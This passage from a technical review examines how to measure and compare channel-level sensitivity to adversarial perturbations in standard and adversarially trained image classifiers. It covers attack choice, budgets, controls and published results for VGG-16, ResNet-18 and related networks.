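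Dividing both sets by 3, the overall maximum, gives gaps of 0, 0.33 and 0.083 and keeps the original order. A shared divisor is safer for any comparison between natural and adversarial images.

### One class or all classes

Yan and colleagues average over the test images of a single class. Bai and colleagues do not specify a class for the magnitudes, but they count frequencies within a single class, such as class 0 of CIFAR-10. For ImageNet, they group 5,900 validation images of dogs from more than a hundred classes.

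Averaging over all classes can hide a gap between clean and adversarial activation. Suppose an attack lowers a channel's activation by 3 on airplanes, which make up a tenth of the images, and raises it by 1/3 on everything else. The gap is −3 within the airplane class, but 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0 over all images. A channel that supports one class is likely to behave roughly like this. If that class is airplanes, lowering the channel's activation helps an attack on an airplane image, while an attack on a truck image may well raise it.

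Using a single class also makes it easier to relate a gap to the logits, because every image then has the same correct label, though the wrong label may still vary. A finding for one class may not hold for another, so one should compute the scores for every class and report the spread.

### What counts as active

"1% of the largest channel" can be read in at least three ways, because the largest value could come from the same image, from the class averages or from all the images together. Suppose the strongest channel has the value 1 on a particular image, averages 5 over the class and reaches 20 on another image. The three thresholds are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.2, so a channel at 0.03 on the first image is active only under the first threshold. Neither Bai and colleagues nor Yan and colleagues specify which they used. The element-wise scaling paper sets the threshold at 1% of the maximum of all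 activations and applies it to the output of the last block, before pooling.

In an appendix, Bai and colleagues give yet another version of the rule, in which a channel is active if its activation *count* is above 1% of the largest count. This version is incomplete, because counting activations already requires a criterion for being active. The definition in their main text, which compares values, is the one to implement.

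The same appendix reports results for thresholds of 0.5%, 1% and 5%, with some noise but no change in the general pattern. The test covers only adversarially trained networks, with and without the paper's own method, so it doesn't show that the counts for a standard network are equally stable. The threshold may matter more in some networks. With one version of Yan and colleagues' defence, the channels that hardly affect the prediction have magnitudes below 5% of the largest channel's, so raising the threshold from 1% to 5% could reclassify many of them.

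A threshold that depends on the largest channel can also reclassify a channel whose magnitude hasn't changed. In the three-channel example, the threshold rises from 0.02 to 0.03 because channel B rises. A fourth channel that stayed at 0.025 would go from active to inactive. Using the natural image's threshold for both images in a pair avoids this.

Rescaling causes a related problem. Multiplying only the largest channel by 10 raises the threshold tenfold, so many other channels may fall below it even though the network's outputs stay the same. Multiplying the whole layer by one number does not change the frequencies, because the threshold grows by the same factor. Because the threshold is dynamic, Bai and colleagues advise comparing frequencies only between natural and adversarial images within one model, which excludes comparing the height of a standard network's frequency curve with that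 of an adversarially trained network's.

Average pooling before applying the threshold makes it harder for a channel that responds in only one small place to count as active. If only one of a map's 16 positions is nonzero, its value must exceed 16 times the threshold.

Changes in activation frequency can also cancel out. If an attack switches a channel on for 100 images and off for 100 others, $n_k'$ equals $n_k$. Counting the two kinds of switch separately avoids this and takes one more line of code.

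One can also count how many channels are active on each image. The average per image is $\sum_k n_k / N$, because summing the frequencies over all channels gives the same total as summing the number of active channels over all images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) counts features from a sparse autoencoder instead of channels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions out of many, so its features can be mixtures of channels. In a ResNet-18, PGD images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last group of layers, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 times in the earlier groups. The single-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues raised the count in the last group by only 2%. These counts do not identify which features are active.

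### The order of the channels in a plot

All three papers plot the scores as curves over the 512 channels, and the order of the channels affects how the curves look. Bai and colleagues sort the frequencies by their values on natural images, and the element-wise scaling paper does the same for both scores. Under attack, the frequency can only rise for a channel at the right-hand end of such a plot that is active on no natural image, and can only fall for one at the left-hand end that is active on all of them. Any change in the activations, even a random one, therefore tends to make the adversarial curve look flatter than the natural one.

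Yan and colleagues instead sort channels by their weight for the class. This weight doesn't depend on the activations, so the artefact does not arise. They call a channel positively relevant if its weight is above zero and negatively relevant otherwise. Adding the same number to a channel's weights for all classes can change these signs, but it shifts all logits equally and so leaves every probability unchanged. Subtracting the channel's average weight over the classes before sorting removes this ambiguity. The correction is probably small in practice, since weight decay pulls that average towards zero.

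### What each score suits

σ suits layers inside the network, where the next convolution reads individual positions. A 2×2 kernel with weights 1, 0, 0, −1 outputs 4 for channel A's natural map and −4 for its adversarial map, although the pooled value is the same. At a penultimate layer with global average pooling, where such movement cancels out, $D$ is the better measure of how much a channel changes on individual images.

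The magnitude gap is suited to measuring how much an attack raises or lowers each penultimate-layer channel on average. Multiplying a channel's gap by the difference between its weights for the wrong and the right class estimates its contribution to the error. If that difference is 0.1 for channel B and 2 for channel C, B moves the logits 0.1 towards the wrong class and C moves them 0.5, even though B's gap is four times as large.

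The sensitivity ratio is useful for comparing channels or layers whose activations have different scales, as long as the natural maps are not close to zero. Channel C's ratio of 25 mostly reflects its near-zero activation before the attack.

Activation frequency works better for channels like C, because it records that a nearly inactive channel has switched on without dividing by a tiny number. It helps find channels that natural images of a class rarely activate but adversarial images often do. It does not measure how strongly a channel responds, so the channel's magnitude gap and weights are also needed to judge whether it affects the label. *Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024), which studies networks that suddenly lose their robustness during adversarial training, instead uses the size of the activation difference and masks channels where it exceeds a fixed cut-off. Unlike a top-$k$ list,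 a fixed cut-off can select no channels when none of them changes much.

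## How to choose the attack, the images and the controls

All the scores described so far require adversarial images as input, but the scores alone don't show whether the attack that produced those images worked. If the attack fails, channel activations barely change and the network looks as stable as a robust one would.

### The attack

PGD usually changes the image to raise the cross-entropy loss, the standard training loss for classifiers. This works on many networks but fails on others. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced such failures to the loss and to the fixed step size.

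The loss fails when a network's logits are far apart. Suppose they are 300 for the correct class and 100 and 50 for two wrong ones. The wrong classes then have probabilities below $10^{-86}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is also zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point, and σ measures at most the response to a random start. One CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested had 81.3% accuracy on natural images and 79.7% under an improved PGD with this loss, but other attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.2%. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted labels, made PGD far more effective.

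Their alternative is the difference of logits ratio,

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_y$ is the correct class's logit and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For 300, 100 and 50 it is −200/250 = −0.8, and for 30, 10 and 5 it is also −0.8.

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adapts its step size during the attack, starting at 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving, then resumes from the best image so far. Over 43 networks, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy, 54.0% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, and 48.5% under Auto-PGD with DLR, so the loss mattered more than the step size. The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength, because with a fixed step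 the loss levels off after a few iterations.

AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using cross-entropy loss and the other using the difference of logits ratio loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. AutoAttack was tested on 49 published networks and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one, with a drop of more than 10 points for 13 networks. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test.

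AutoAttack is still the common standard for measuring robustness. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates the choice of attacks in an ensemble, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports AutoAttack alongside PGD-20 and PGD-100. The public leaderboard RobustBench also accepts attacks tailored to one defence, especially where AutoAttack may overestimate robustness.

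Tailored attacks matter most for defences that alter activations, and people often want to score networks with these defences. One such defence, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest activations in a layer. Its robust accuracy was reported as 52.4% in the original paper, but was 18.5% under AutoAttack and is listed on RobustBench as 7.4% after 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of Auto-PGD. On a different network with the same defence, a tailored attack reduced robust accuracy to 0.16%. Channel scores computed with the original attack would have shown little beyond how the network resisted that attack.

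AutoAttack is better for checking an attack than for producing the images to score. It mixes different kinds of perturbation, since FAB stops near the decision boundary while PGD keeps raising the loss. Some code may also return the natural image when every attack fails, which adds zeros to σ, mostly for the more robust network. It is sensible to score with Auto-PGD alone and compare robust accuracy under it with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. For eleven ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under PGD-100 than under AutoAttack. A gap of 20 points would mean the scoring attack is failing.

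Two other checks take less compute. If doubling the number of steps raises σ noticeably, the attack had not converged. The attack should also remove nearly all of a standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. RobustBench's standard entry, for example, drops from 94.78% to 0.0%.

### Targeted or untargeted

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen one. Trying nine target classes and keeping the best result usually works better than an untargeted attack. With the DLR loss, this lowered robust accuracy in 35 of 36 of Croce and Hein's comparisons on colour images, in one case from 49.4% to 37.5%. Targeting a single arbitrary class is harder, so it often fails where an untargeted attack succeeds.

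An untargeted attack is the natural choice for a general comparison of two networks, while a targeted one suits questions about a particular class. Zhang and colleagues found that the most sensitive channels in the lower layers were largely the same for every target class, while those in the upper layers varied a lot. Averaging over targets can therefore hide much of what happens in the upper layers. An untargeted attack also averages over wrong classes, but the network determines their proportions, so the wrong labels it produced are worth reporting.

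### How the studied networks compare with the strongest

The adversarially trained VGG-16 of Zhang and colleagues had 37.2% robust accuracy at ε = 8 under ten-step PGD, and the figure would probably be lower under AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that 98 robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 53.4% under AutoAttack. In April 2026, the best model on RobustBench had 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% accuracy on natural images. It was a WideResNet-94-16, a very large convolutional network trained with 300 million synthetic images. The best plain ResNet-18 on the list had 55.5% robust accuracy.

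CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are harder. The top CIFAR-100 entry on RobustBench reaches 42.7% robust accuracy, and the eleven ImageNet classifiers mentioned above range from 38.8% to 53.6% under AutoAttack at ε = 4. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), the ImageNet leader is a Swin-L, a transformer rather than a conventional convolutional network. Findings about channels in a small VGG or ResNet may not carry over to any of these leading models.

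### The budget

Attacking both networks with the same ε shows how far the same pixel budget moves each network's channels. A separate ε for each network, chosen to give both the same robust accuracy, shows whether their channels move equally far when the attack does equal damage.

The answers can differ a lot. These are Zhang and colleagues' sensitivity ratios for the last four convolutional layers of VGG-16:

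| | Standard, ε = 8 | Standard, ε = 2 | Standard, ε = 1 | Adversarially trained, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 1.18 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Layer 11 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Layer 12 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Layer 13 | 1.88 | 1.48 | 1.08 | 0.66 |
| Robust accuracy | 0.1% | 20.6% | not reported | 37.2% |

At ε = 8, the standard network's ratios are 1.7 to 2.8 times the other network's. But the attack has destroyed nearly all of the standard network's accuracy, while the other network still classifies 37.2% of the images correctly. The standard network would match that accuracy at some budget below 2. If that budget is close to 1, the networks' ratios are almost the same in three of the four layers and still differ in layer 13. Without the standard network's accuracy at ε = 1, one can't tell how much of the gap would remain at equal accuracy.

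Even with equal budgets, the size of the gap between the networks depends on ε. In layer 13, the standard network's ratio is about 10 times the adversarially trained network's at ε = 1 but less than 3 times at ε = 8, because the standard network's ratio rises steeply at first and then levels off. A claim such as "adversarial training reduces sensitivity by a factor of three" is therefore incomplete without the budget, and a curve over several budgets is much more informative than one number.

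Accuracies can be matched by adjusting ε for each network until all of them misclassify the same share of the images they originally got right. Unlike raw robust accuracy, this share accounts for differences in accuracy on natural images. The number of steps should stay fixed, and the step size should scale with ε.

If channels in the adversarially trained network move less at equal ε but just as far at equal damage, training has made the channels harder to move by changing pixels, but the same movement still causes errors. If they move less in both comparisons, a smaller movement is enough to cause an error in that network, which is hardly a sign of robustness.

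### The images

Attacks succeed on different images in different networks, so keeping only the images where the attack succeeds gives each network a different test set. Of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Zhang and colleagues' standard network classifies 9,110 correctly before the attack and about 10 after it at ε = 8. Their adversarially trained network goes from 8,510 to 3,720. If the attack never corrects a mistake, it causes errors on about 9,100 images in the first network and 4,790 in the second. The second set therefore excludes the 3,720 images that the adversarially trained network still classifies correctly, which are the ones where adversarial training worked.

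Suppose a channel in the adversarially trained network moves by 1 on images whose prediction flips and by 0.4 on an equal number whose prediction doesn't, while a comparable channel in the standard network moves by 2 on every image. Over all pairs, σ is 0.7 in the adversarially trained network and 2 in the standard one, a factor of 2.9. Counting only successful attacks raises the first σ to 1 and reduces the factor to 2. This restriction could also bias the comparison the other way, since images close to the decision boundary may flip after only a small movement.

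Keeping only successful attacks makes sense for studying what happens inside the network during an error. Zhang and colleagues do this when they compare a channel's sensitivity with its contribution to the wrong class. A comparison of two networks this way should use the images that flipped in both. With the numbers above, at least 9,100 + 4,790 − 10,000 = 3,890 images would qualify.

Images that a network already misclassifies cause a similar problem, because the attack has no correct label to overturn. *Investigating and Unmasking Feature-Level Vulnerabilities of CNNs to Adversarial Perturbations* (Coppola and Lee, 2024) uses only images that its network classifies correctly and has not seen in training. A comparison of two networks should use only images that both classify correctly, since adversarially trained networks make more mistakes on natural images. Bunzel puts the average drop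 in accuracy at 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 models that have an exact standard counterpart.

For most comparisons, the best choice is to use all pairs from the images that both networks classify correctly and to report σ separately for successes and failures. If the success rate differs between classes, the class balance of these two groups is also worth checking.

### The layer

Early layers have few channels, so exhaustive tests are possible, but many later layers can still amplify or cancel a change there. At the penultimate layer, each channel's effect on the logits is easy to calculate. Intermediate layers help locate where two networks start to differ, which requires scores from all of them.

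Both networks must be recorded at the same point, before or after batch normalisation and the ReLU. For a residual network, one should also say whether this point is before or after the skip connection is added.

Some software lets a ReLU overwrite its input in memory to save space, so values recorded "before the ReLU" may be values after it. If the recorded values include no negative numbers, this has probably happened. A ReLU can't enlarge a difference, so if σ is higher at its output than at its input, the recording is wrong.

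### Noise of the same size

A high σ may only mean that a channel reacts to any change in the image. Random noise of the same size can test this. For each image, keep the size of every pixel change the attack made and choose its sign at random. Apart from any clipping at black or white, the noise $\eta_i$ then has the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms as the attack. Comparing the two gives

$$q_k = \frac{\sum_i \left\| A_k(x_i') - A_k(x_i) \right\|_1}{\sum_i \left\| A_k(x_i + \eta_i) - A_k(x_i) \right\|_1}.$$

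A channel with σ = 1 under attack and 0.9 under noise has $q$ = 1.1, so the attack's direction has little effect on it. A channel with σ = 0.5 under attack and 0.05 under noise has $q$ = 10, so the direction has a much larger effect. Rescaling a channel multiplies both sums by the same factor, so $q$ does not change.

In the first layer, $q$ has an upper limit because a 3×3 kernel has only 27 inputs. If $a_j$ is a weight times the change in its pixel value, the attack changes the output by at most $\sum_j |a_j|$, which is no more than $\sqrt{27} \approx 5.2$ times $\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}$. With random signs, the root-mean-square change is $\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}$, and the mean absolute change is smaller by a factor of at most $\sqrt{2}$. So $q$ before the ReLU can't exceed about 7.3, apart from sampling error, and a first-layer $q$ of 30 means the code has a bug.

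Randomizing the signs of the perturbation also breaks up any smooth pattern in it. Adding a perturbation made for a different image is a stricter control, because it keeps the pattern and removes only the fit to the image being tested.

Zhang and colleagues compare PGD with Gaussian noise from a standard set of corrupted images with five severity levels. These levels don't match the attack's norm, so a difference between the PGD and noise results could come from the size of the perturbation or from its direction.

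### Seeds, dead channels and stable rankings

Two networks trained the same way from different random starting weights also differ in their scores. Zhang and colleagues repeated their random-channel controls three times, but for VGG-16 they compared only one standard network with one adversarially trained network. Those repeats can't measure how much σ varies between training runs.

Robust accuracy is fairly stable across seeds, but channel scores may not be, since very different weights can give the same accuracy. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small residual network had 46.95% accuracy under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 0.54 points over three seeds.

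The sample size for comparing training methods is the number of networks, because the 512 channels of one layer all come from the same training run and are not independent evidence. If the training method made no difference, the chance that all $n$ standard networks would have a higher average σ than all $n$ adversarially trained ones is 1 in $\binom{2n}{n}$. That is 1 in 6 for two networks of each kind, 1 in 20 for three and 1 in 252 for five.

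Dead channels, which output zero after the ReLU on every image, distort a layer's average σ. A dead channel has σ = 0 after the ReLU, but this isn't evidence that it resists attack. If half of a layer's channels die during adversarial training and the rest don't change, the layer's average σ halves. This is a realistic possibility, since Mądry and colleagues found many inactive filters in one of their own networks. One should count dead channels after the ReLU even if σ is measured before it, because a channel with only negative values before the ReLU can have a large σ there and no effect on the next layer. The average should cover only live channels.

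To check that a ranking is stable, you can split the images into two halves, rank the channels on each half and count how many channels appear in both top groups. If each top group has 51 of 512 channels, two random groups would share about 5, so an overlap of 10 would be poor and one of 45 good. This count is more informative than a rank correlation over all channels, which depends mostly on channels outside the top groups. It is also worth repeating the ranking with a different random start for PGD, because PGD finds very different perturbations for the same image from different starts.

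The channels with the highest σ on one set of images rank highest partly by chance, so their average σ on that set is too high. Selecting channels on one half of the images and reporting their σ on the other half removes this bias. The bias matters most for small samples, such as the 200 images that Zhang and colleagues use to reselect channels during training.

A ranking may also depend on the attack. Coppola and Lee tested a standard ResNet-20 with Auto-PGD and two attacks of a different type. Instead of σ, they measured each first-layer channel's effect on the output. The same channels stood out under all three attacks, though the size of the effect differed. This suggests that rankings may hold across attacks, but the test covered only 16 channels in one network, which was not adversarially trained.

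### Comparing channels in different networks

The order of channels in a layer is arbitrary, because reordering them and the next layer's weights to match leaves every output unchanged. Channel 17 in one network therefore does not correspond to channel 17 in another, and subtracting the two networks' σ values channel by channel is meaningless. The exception is when one network was fine-tuned from the other, because their channels probably still correspond.

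The simplest solution is to compare the distributions of σ by their median, top tenth, and share of channels above some value. Plotting two sorted curves together also compares the distributions, but the channels at rank 10 in each curve may be unrelated. Adversarial training could lower every channel's σ or replace sensitive channels with quite different ones, and the sorted curves might look identical in either case.

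Telling these apart requires matching channels first. One way is to run the same natural images through both networks and compute the correlation $\rho_{jk}$ between channel $j$ of the first and channel $k$ of the second, over all images and positions. A standard assignment algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ with the highest total $\sum_j \rho_{j,\pi(j)}$. Correlation ignores scale and constant offsets, so rescaled channels still match. Using separate images for matching and scoring keeps the two steps independent.

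The algorithm pairs every channel, however poor the match, so one should report the correlations and drop weak pairs. Many pairs may be weak, because a feature that occupies one channel in one network can be spread over several in another. Matching two standard networks trained from different seeds provides a baseline. If their σ values disagree widely within pairs, a similar disagreement between a standard and an adversarially trained network is not evidence that adversarial training changed σ.

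Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, avoid matching by describing a whole layer through its response to small changes in chosen input directions. Their experiments also have good controls. They trained groups of networks, selected the directions that best separated two groups, and tested them on images and networks not used in the selection. The separation between two architectures was 1.10, against 0.43 for randomly chosen contrasts and 0.03 after shuffling the group labels. Standard and PGD-trained ResNet-18 networks also separated clearly, at 0.99. These results concern layers, so they don't show that individual channels differ consistently.

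### What a report must state

- The architecture, the training method, the number of seeds, and each network's accuracy on natural images.
- The attack, its loss, steps, step size and restarts, and whether it was targeted.
- ε with its norm and pixel scale, and whether the comparison uses equal budgets or equal damage.
- Robust accuracy under the scoring attack and under AutoAttack, plus a tailored attack if the defence alters activations.
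- The number of images, their classes, whether they were in the training data, and any selection by correct classification or attack success.
- The layer and the exact recording point.
- The formula of the score, including its denominator, and the mean activation on natural images.
- The same score under noise of equal norm.
- The number of dead channels and whether the averages include them.
- The overlap of the top channels between two halves of the images, and the spread of scores across seeds.
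- How channels were matched and how well, or a statement that only distributions were compared.

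## Neuron sensitivity in standard and adversarially trained networks

Zhang and colleagues compared σ in one standard and one adversarially trained network for each of three architectures: VGG-16 and Inception-V3 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes. They attacked each network with untargeted ℓ∞ PGD on the validation images, then sorted the channels of four layers by σ. For each architecture, the adversarially trained network had lower values across the whole range. This is the main comparison of σ between the two kinds of network, but it is thinly documented.

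At ε = 8, the standard VGG-16 has 0.1% accuracy and the adversarially trained one has 37.2%. The difference is much smaller on ImageNet, where accuracy falls from 73.0% to 0.0% for the standard ResNet-18 and from 63.4% to 11.4% for the adversarially trained one. A network can therefore have visibly lower σ and still misclassify nearly 90% of attacked images.

Zhang and colleagues don't report the size of the activations on natural images, so smaller activations could explain some of the lower σ. The sensitivity ratio, which they report for VGG-16 at eight budgets, removes that possibility.

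### A gap that shrinks as the attack grows

These are the ratios at layer 13, the last convolutional layer, measured before the ReLU:

| ε | Standard | Adversarially trained | Standard ÷ adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.11 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 1.48 | 0.23 | 6.4 |
| 3 | 1.66 | 0.33 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.42 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 0.50 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 1.83 | 0.56 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 1.86 | 0.62 | 3.0 |
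| 8 | 1.88 | 0.66 | 2.8 |

The gap shrinks because the standard network's ratio has almost stopped rising by ε = 4. Zhang and colleagues interpret this flattening as a sign that the intermediate layers remove noise. A simpler explanation is that the perturbed maps already have little in common with the clean ones. If the values in a map follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and an unrelated map from the same distribution replaces it, the difference between two such values has a standard deviation √2 times that of either one, so the ratio is about 1.4. For layer 13, whose maps have only four positions, averaging the ratios image by image raises this to roughly 1.5.

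The standard network reaches 1.48 at ε = 2. If its maps resemble the normal case, an attack with a quarter of the usual budget already changes the average channel about as much as replacing the image with an unrelated one. Beyond that point, the ratio can rise only if the adversarial maps become larger than the natural ones or take the opposite sign. Computing the ratio between pairs of different natural images gives a layer's actual ceiling and requires no attack.

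The adversarially trained network's ratio stays well below this ceiling. Zhang and colleagues describe it as directly proportional to ε, which is nearly true for small ε. Proportional growth from 0.11 at ε = 1 would give 0.88 at ε = 8, but the measured value is 0.66. The comparison at ε = 1 better shows how strongly each network responds to a small change, because the factor of 3 at ε = 8 partly reflects the ceiling on the standard network's ratio.

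The gap is smaller when the two networks' accuracies are closer. The factor is 2.2 between the standard network at ε = 2 (20.6% accuracy) and the adversarially trained one at ε = 8 (37.2%). This comparison still slightly favours the adversarially trained network, because the attack leaves the standard one less accurate. If the standard network's accuracy passes 37.2% somewhere between ε = 1 and ε = 2, which seems likely, the factor at equal accuracy is between 1.6 and 2.2. The adversarially trained network therefore makes as many errors as the standard one with about half the relative movement in layer 13. It doesn't tolerate larger shifts in that layer, and its advantage is that the same change in pixels moves the layer much less.

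The ratios after the ReLU are larger and far less regular. In layer 12 of the standard network, the ratio is 5.4 at ε = 1, 20.6 at ε = 2 and 17.3 at ε = 7. Since a change can't exceed the combined size of the two maps, a ratio of 20.6 means the adversarial map is on average at least 19.6 times as large as the natural one. Natural maps close to zero can easily produce such ratios, so the values before the ReLU are a better basis for comparison. However, Zhang and colleagues plot the mean ratio of the sensitive channels only, and they don't specify whether the tabulated ratios cover those channels or all of them.

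### Growth with depth

In both networks, the ratio mostly rises from layer to layer. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), which deals with network traffic instead of images, gives a bound that helps to explain why. Write $\delta_l$ for the change at layer $l$ of a ReLU network and $s_l$ for the largest factor by which the layer's weights can stretch any vector, known as the spectral norm. Then

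$$\|\delta_l\|_2 \le s_l \, \|\delta_{l-1}\|_2 .$$

A ReLU can't enlarge the difference between clean and perturbed activations, so any growth comes from the weights. If three successive layers each have a spectral norm of 3, the difference can grow up to 27 times. It grows that much only if it lies in the direction the weights stretch most at every layer, and an attack searches for a perturbation that comes close to this.

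Guo and colleagues reported that, for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the norm of an ℓ∞ PGD perturbation was 5.4% of the image's norm with standard training and 6.1% with PGD training. If the relative perturbation sizes were similar for the VGG-16 images at ε = 8, the shift relative to the signal grew about 20-fold between the pixels and layer 10 in the standard network and about 7-fold in the adversarially trained one.

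After layer 10 the pattern is less tidy:

| Layer | Standard, ε = 1 | Adversarially trained, ε = 1 | Factor at ε = 1 | Factor at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 11 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 5 | 1.7 |
| 13 | 1.08 | 0.11 | 10 | 2.8 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ratio climbs faster in the standard network. This is true from layer 10 to layer 13 overall, but not from layer 10 to layer 12, where the gap between the networks narrows. The ceiling is only part of the reason, because even when the two networks have similar ratios at layer 10 (the standard network at ε = 1 and the adversarially trained one at ε = 8), the standard network's ratio climbs no faster until layer 13. Between layers 12 and 13, the adversarially trained network's ratio falls by 24% to 31% at all eight budgets.

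In VGG-16, most of the difference has appeared by layer 10. It shrinks somewhat over the next two layers, and the last layer reverses that decrease. With only one network of each kind, it is impossible to tell whether this pattern is due to adversarial training or specific to this pair.

Steady growth with depth may not be typical either. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) compared clean images with attacked and harmlessly transformed versions across 12 dataset-model combinations. Growth beyond the harmless reference was much more common under attack, and the largest jump between layers often accounted for most of the total growth. Averaging over many images can hide such jumps if they happen at different layers for different images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* found a sudden rise in active features in the last group of ResNet-18 layers, which also fits a concentrated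 effect better than a gradual one.

### How much of the drop training would produce anyway

Adversarial training minimises the loss on perturbed images. A network that classifies more of these images correctly will usually have smaller shifts in its late layers, at least along the directions that affect the final layer's output. If σ fell only in layer 13, the drop would add little information beyond the robust accuracy.

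The size of the drop and its spread over the layers are more informative. In the adversarially trained VGG-16, the relative shift at ε = 1 is already an eighth of the standard network's by layer 10. The training objective does not refer to that layer, so a robust network could instead let a large shift reach it and cancel the shift in layers 11 to 13. Zhang and colleagues also found lower σ in the first convolutional layer, but that result uses raw σ and is open to the objection about scale.

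Gaussian noise provides evidence that is further from the training objective, because the adversarially trained network never saw such noise in training. These are the accuracies of the two VGG-16 networks at the five severity levels:

| Network | Natural images | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.1% | 82.7% | 68.5% | 53.1% | 45.8% | 39.9% |
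| Adversarially trained | 85.1% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 80.9% | 79.5% |

The adversarially trained network loses less than 6 points at the highest level, while the standard one loses more than half its accuracy. The effect of adversarial training on this network was therefore not specific to PGD. However, Guo and colleagues found that adversarially robust models can still be vulnerable to corruptions such as snow and blur.

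In the standard network, the ratio climbs with depth under PGD, but under noise it peaks at the third layer, drops suddenly, and then rises again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the early layers, which detect edges and textures, respond strongly to fine-grained noise.

A toy calculation shows how the drop and the later rise could occur without any special mechanism. In a stack of three identical layers that each triple one direction out of 100 and halve the other 99, an attack of length 1 along the tripled direction grows to 3, 9 and 27. Noise of the same initial length, spread evenly over all 100 directions, has a typical length of 0.58 after the first layer, 0.93 after the second and 2.7 after the third. The noise shrinks at first because most of it lies in directions that the layers halve, then grows as the small part in the tripled direction becomes the largest part. Real layers differ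 from one another and have ReLUs between them, so this calculation can at best explain the pattern of a drop followed by a rise, not the measured values.

### Attacks aimed at different classes

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether attacks with different target classes disturb the same channels. They ran targeted PGD on the standard VGG-16 toward each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and on the standard ResNet-18 toward ten ImageNet classes. For each layer, they compared the most sensitive channels across the ten targets. These channels were very similar in the early layers but varied a lot in the late ones.

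They used two measures of agreement. The total Jaccard index is the number of channels that appear in all ten lists, divided by the number that appear in at least one. If 15 channels are common to all lists and 30 appear somewhere, it is 0.5. The other measure averages, over pairs of lists, a similarity based on Levenshtein distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one list into the other. By the formula they print, two lists of equal length with no channel in common score 0.5 and not 0. (They report a value of 0.46 in a related comparison, so their code probably counts a substitution as two edits.)

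The pairwise measure could favour the early layers simply because they have fewer channels, which makes random lists overlap more. If the lists had 20 channels in every layer, as they do at the last pooling layer, two random lists would share about 6 channels in a layer of 64 and fewer than 1 in a layer of 512. The Jaccard index doesn't have this problem. Even with 64 channels, ten random lists would have on average fewer than 0.001 channels in common, so strong agreement among all ten can't be luck.

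Agreement among the ten lists in the early layers doesn't show that the attacks exploit the same flaws there, which is what Zhang and colleagues propose. They ranked the channels by raw σ, so a channel with a large scale can top the list whatever the attack's target. An eleventh list, made from noise of equal norm, would test this. If it matched the other ten, the top channels would be the ones that react most to any change.

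The lists are almost bound to disagree in the late layers, because an attack that raises the logit for "ship" has to move channels that the final weights connect to "ship", and those partly differ from the channels for "frog". The experiment covered only standard networks, so it does not show whether adversarial training changes how much the lists overlap.

### Other convolutional networks

The closest independent check comes from Madaan and colleagues, whose vulnerability score is nearly the same as σ. They measured it after the ReLU, averaged it over channels and layers, and trained every network from five seeds. The attack was 40-step PGD with ε = 0.03 on the 0–1 scale, just under 8/255. On CIFAR-10, the average shift in VGG-16 was 0.077 for standard training and 0.050 for adversarial training, with standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.002 across seeds. On CIFAR-100, the values were 0.143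 and 0.079. For a small network on MNIST, attacked with a much larger perturbation budget, they were 0.129 and 0.045. The differences are large compared with the spread across seeds, so the choice of seed is not a plausible explanation.

The true gap on CIFAR-10 may be larger than the measured one. The standard network kept 13.8% accuracy under the attack and 13.7% after 1,000 steps, whereas a good attack at this budget reduces accuracy to almost zero. PGD evidently failed to find adversarial examples that exist for some images, which tends to lower the standard network's average shift.

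The same experiments show how poorly the average predicts robustness once the training methods differ more widely:

| VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 | Average shift | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.077 | 13.8% |
| Standard with Bayesian pruning | 0.037 | 14.3% |
| Adversarial training | 0.050 | 49.9% |
| Adversarial training after standard pretraining | 0.041 | 52.3% |
| Adversarial training with weight pruning | 0.034 | 47.4% |
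| TRADES | 0.045 | 52.1% |
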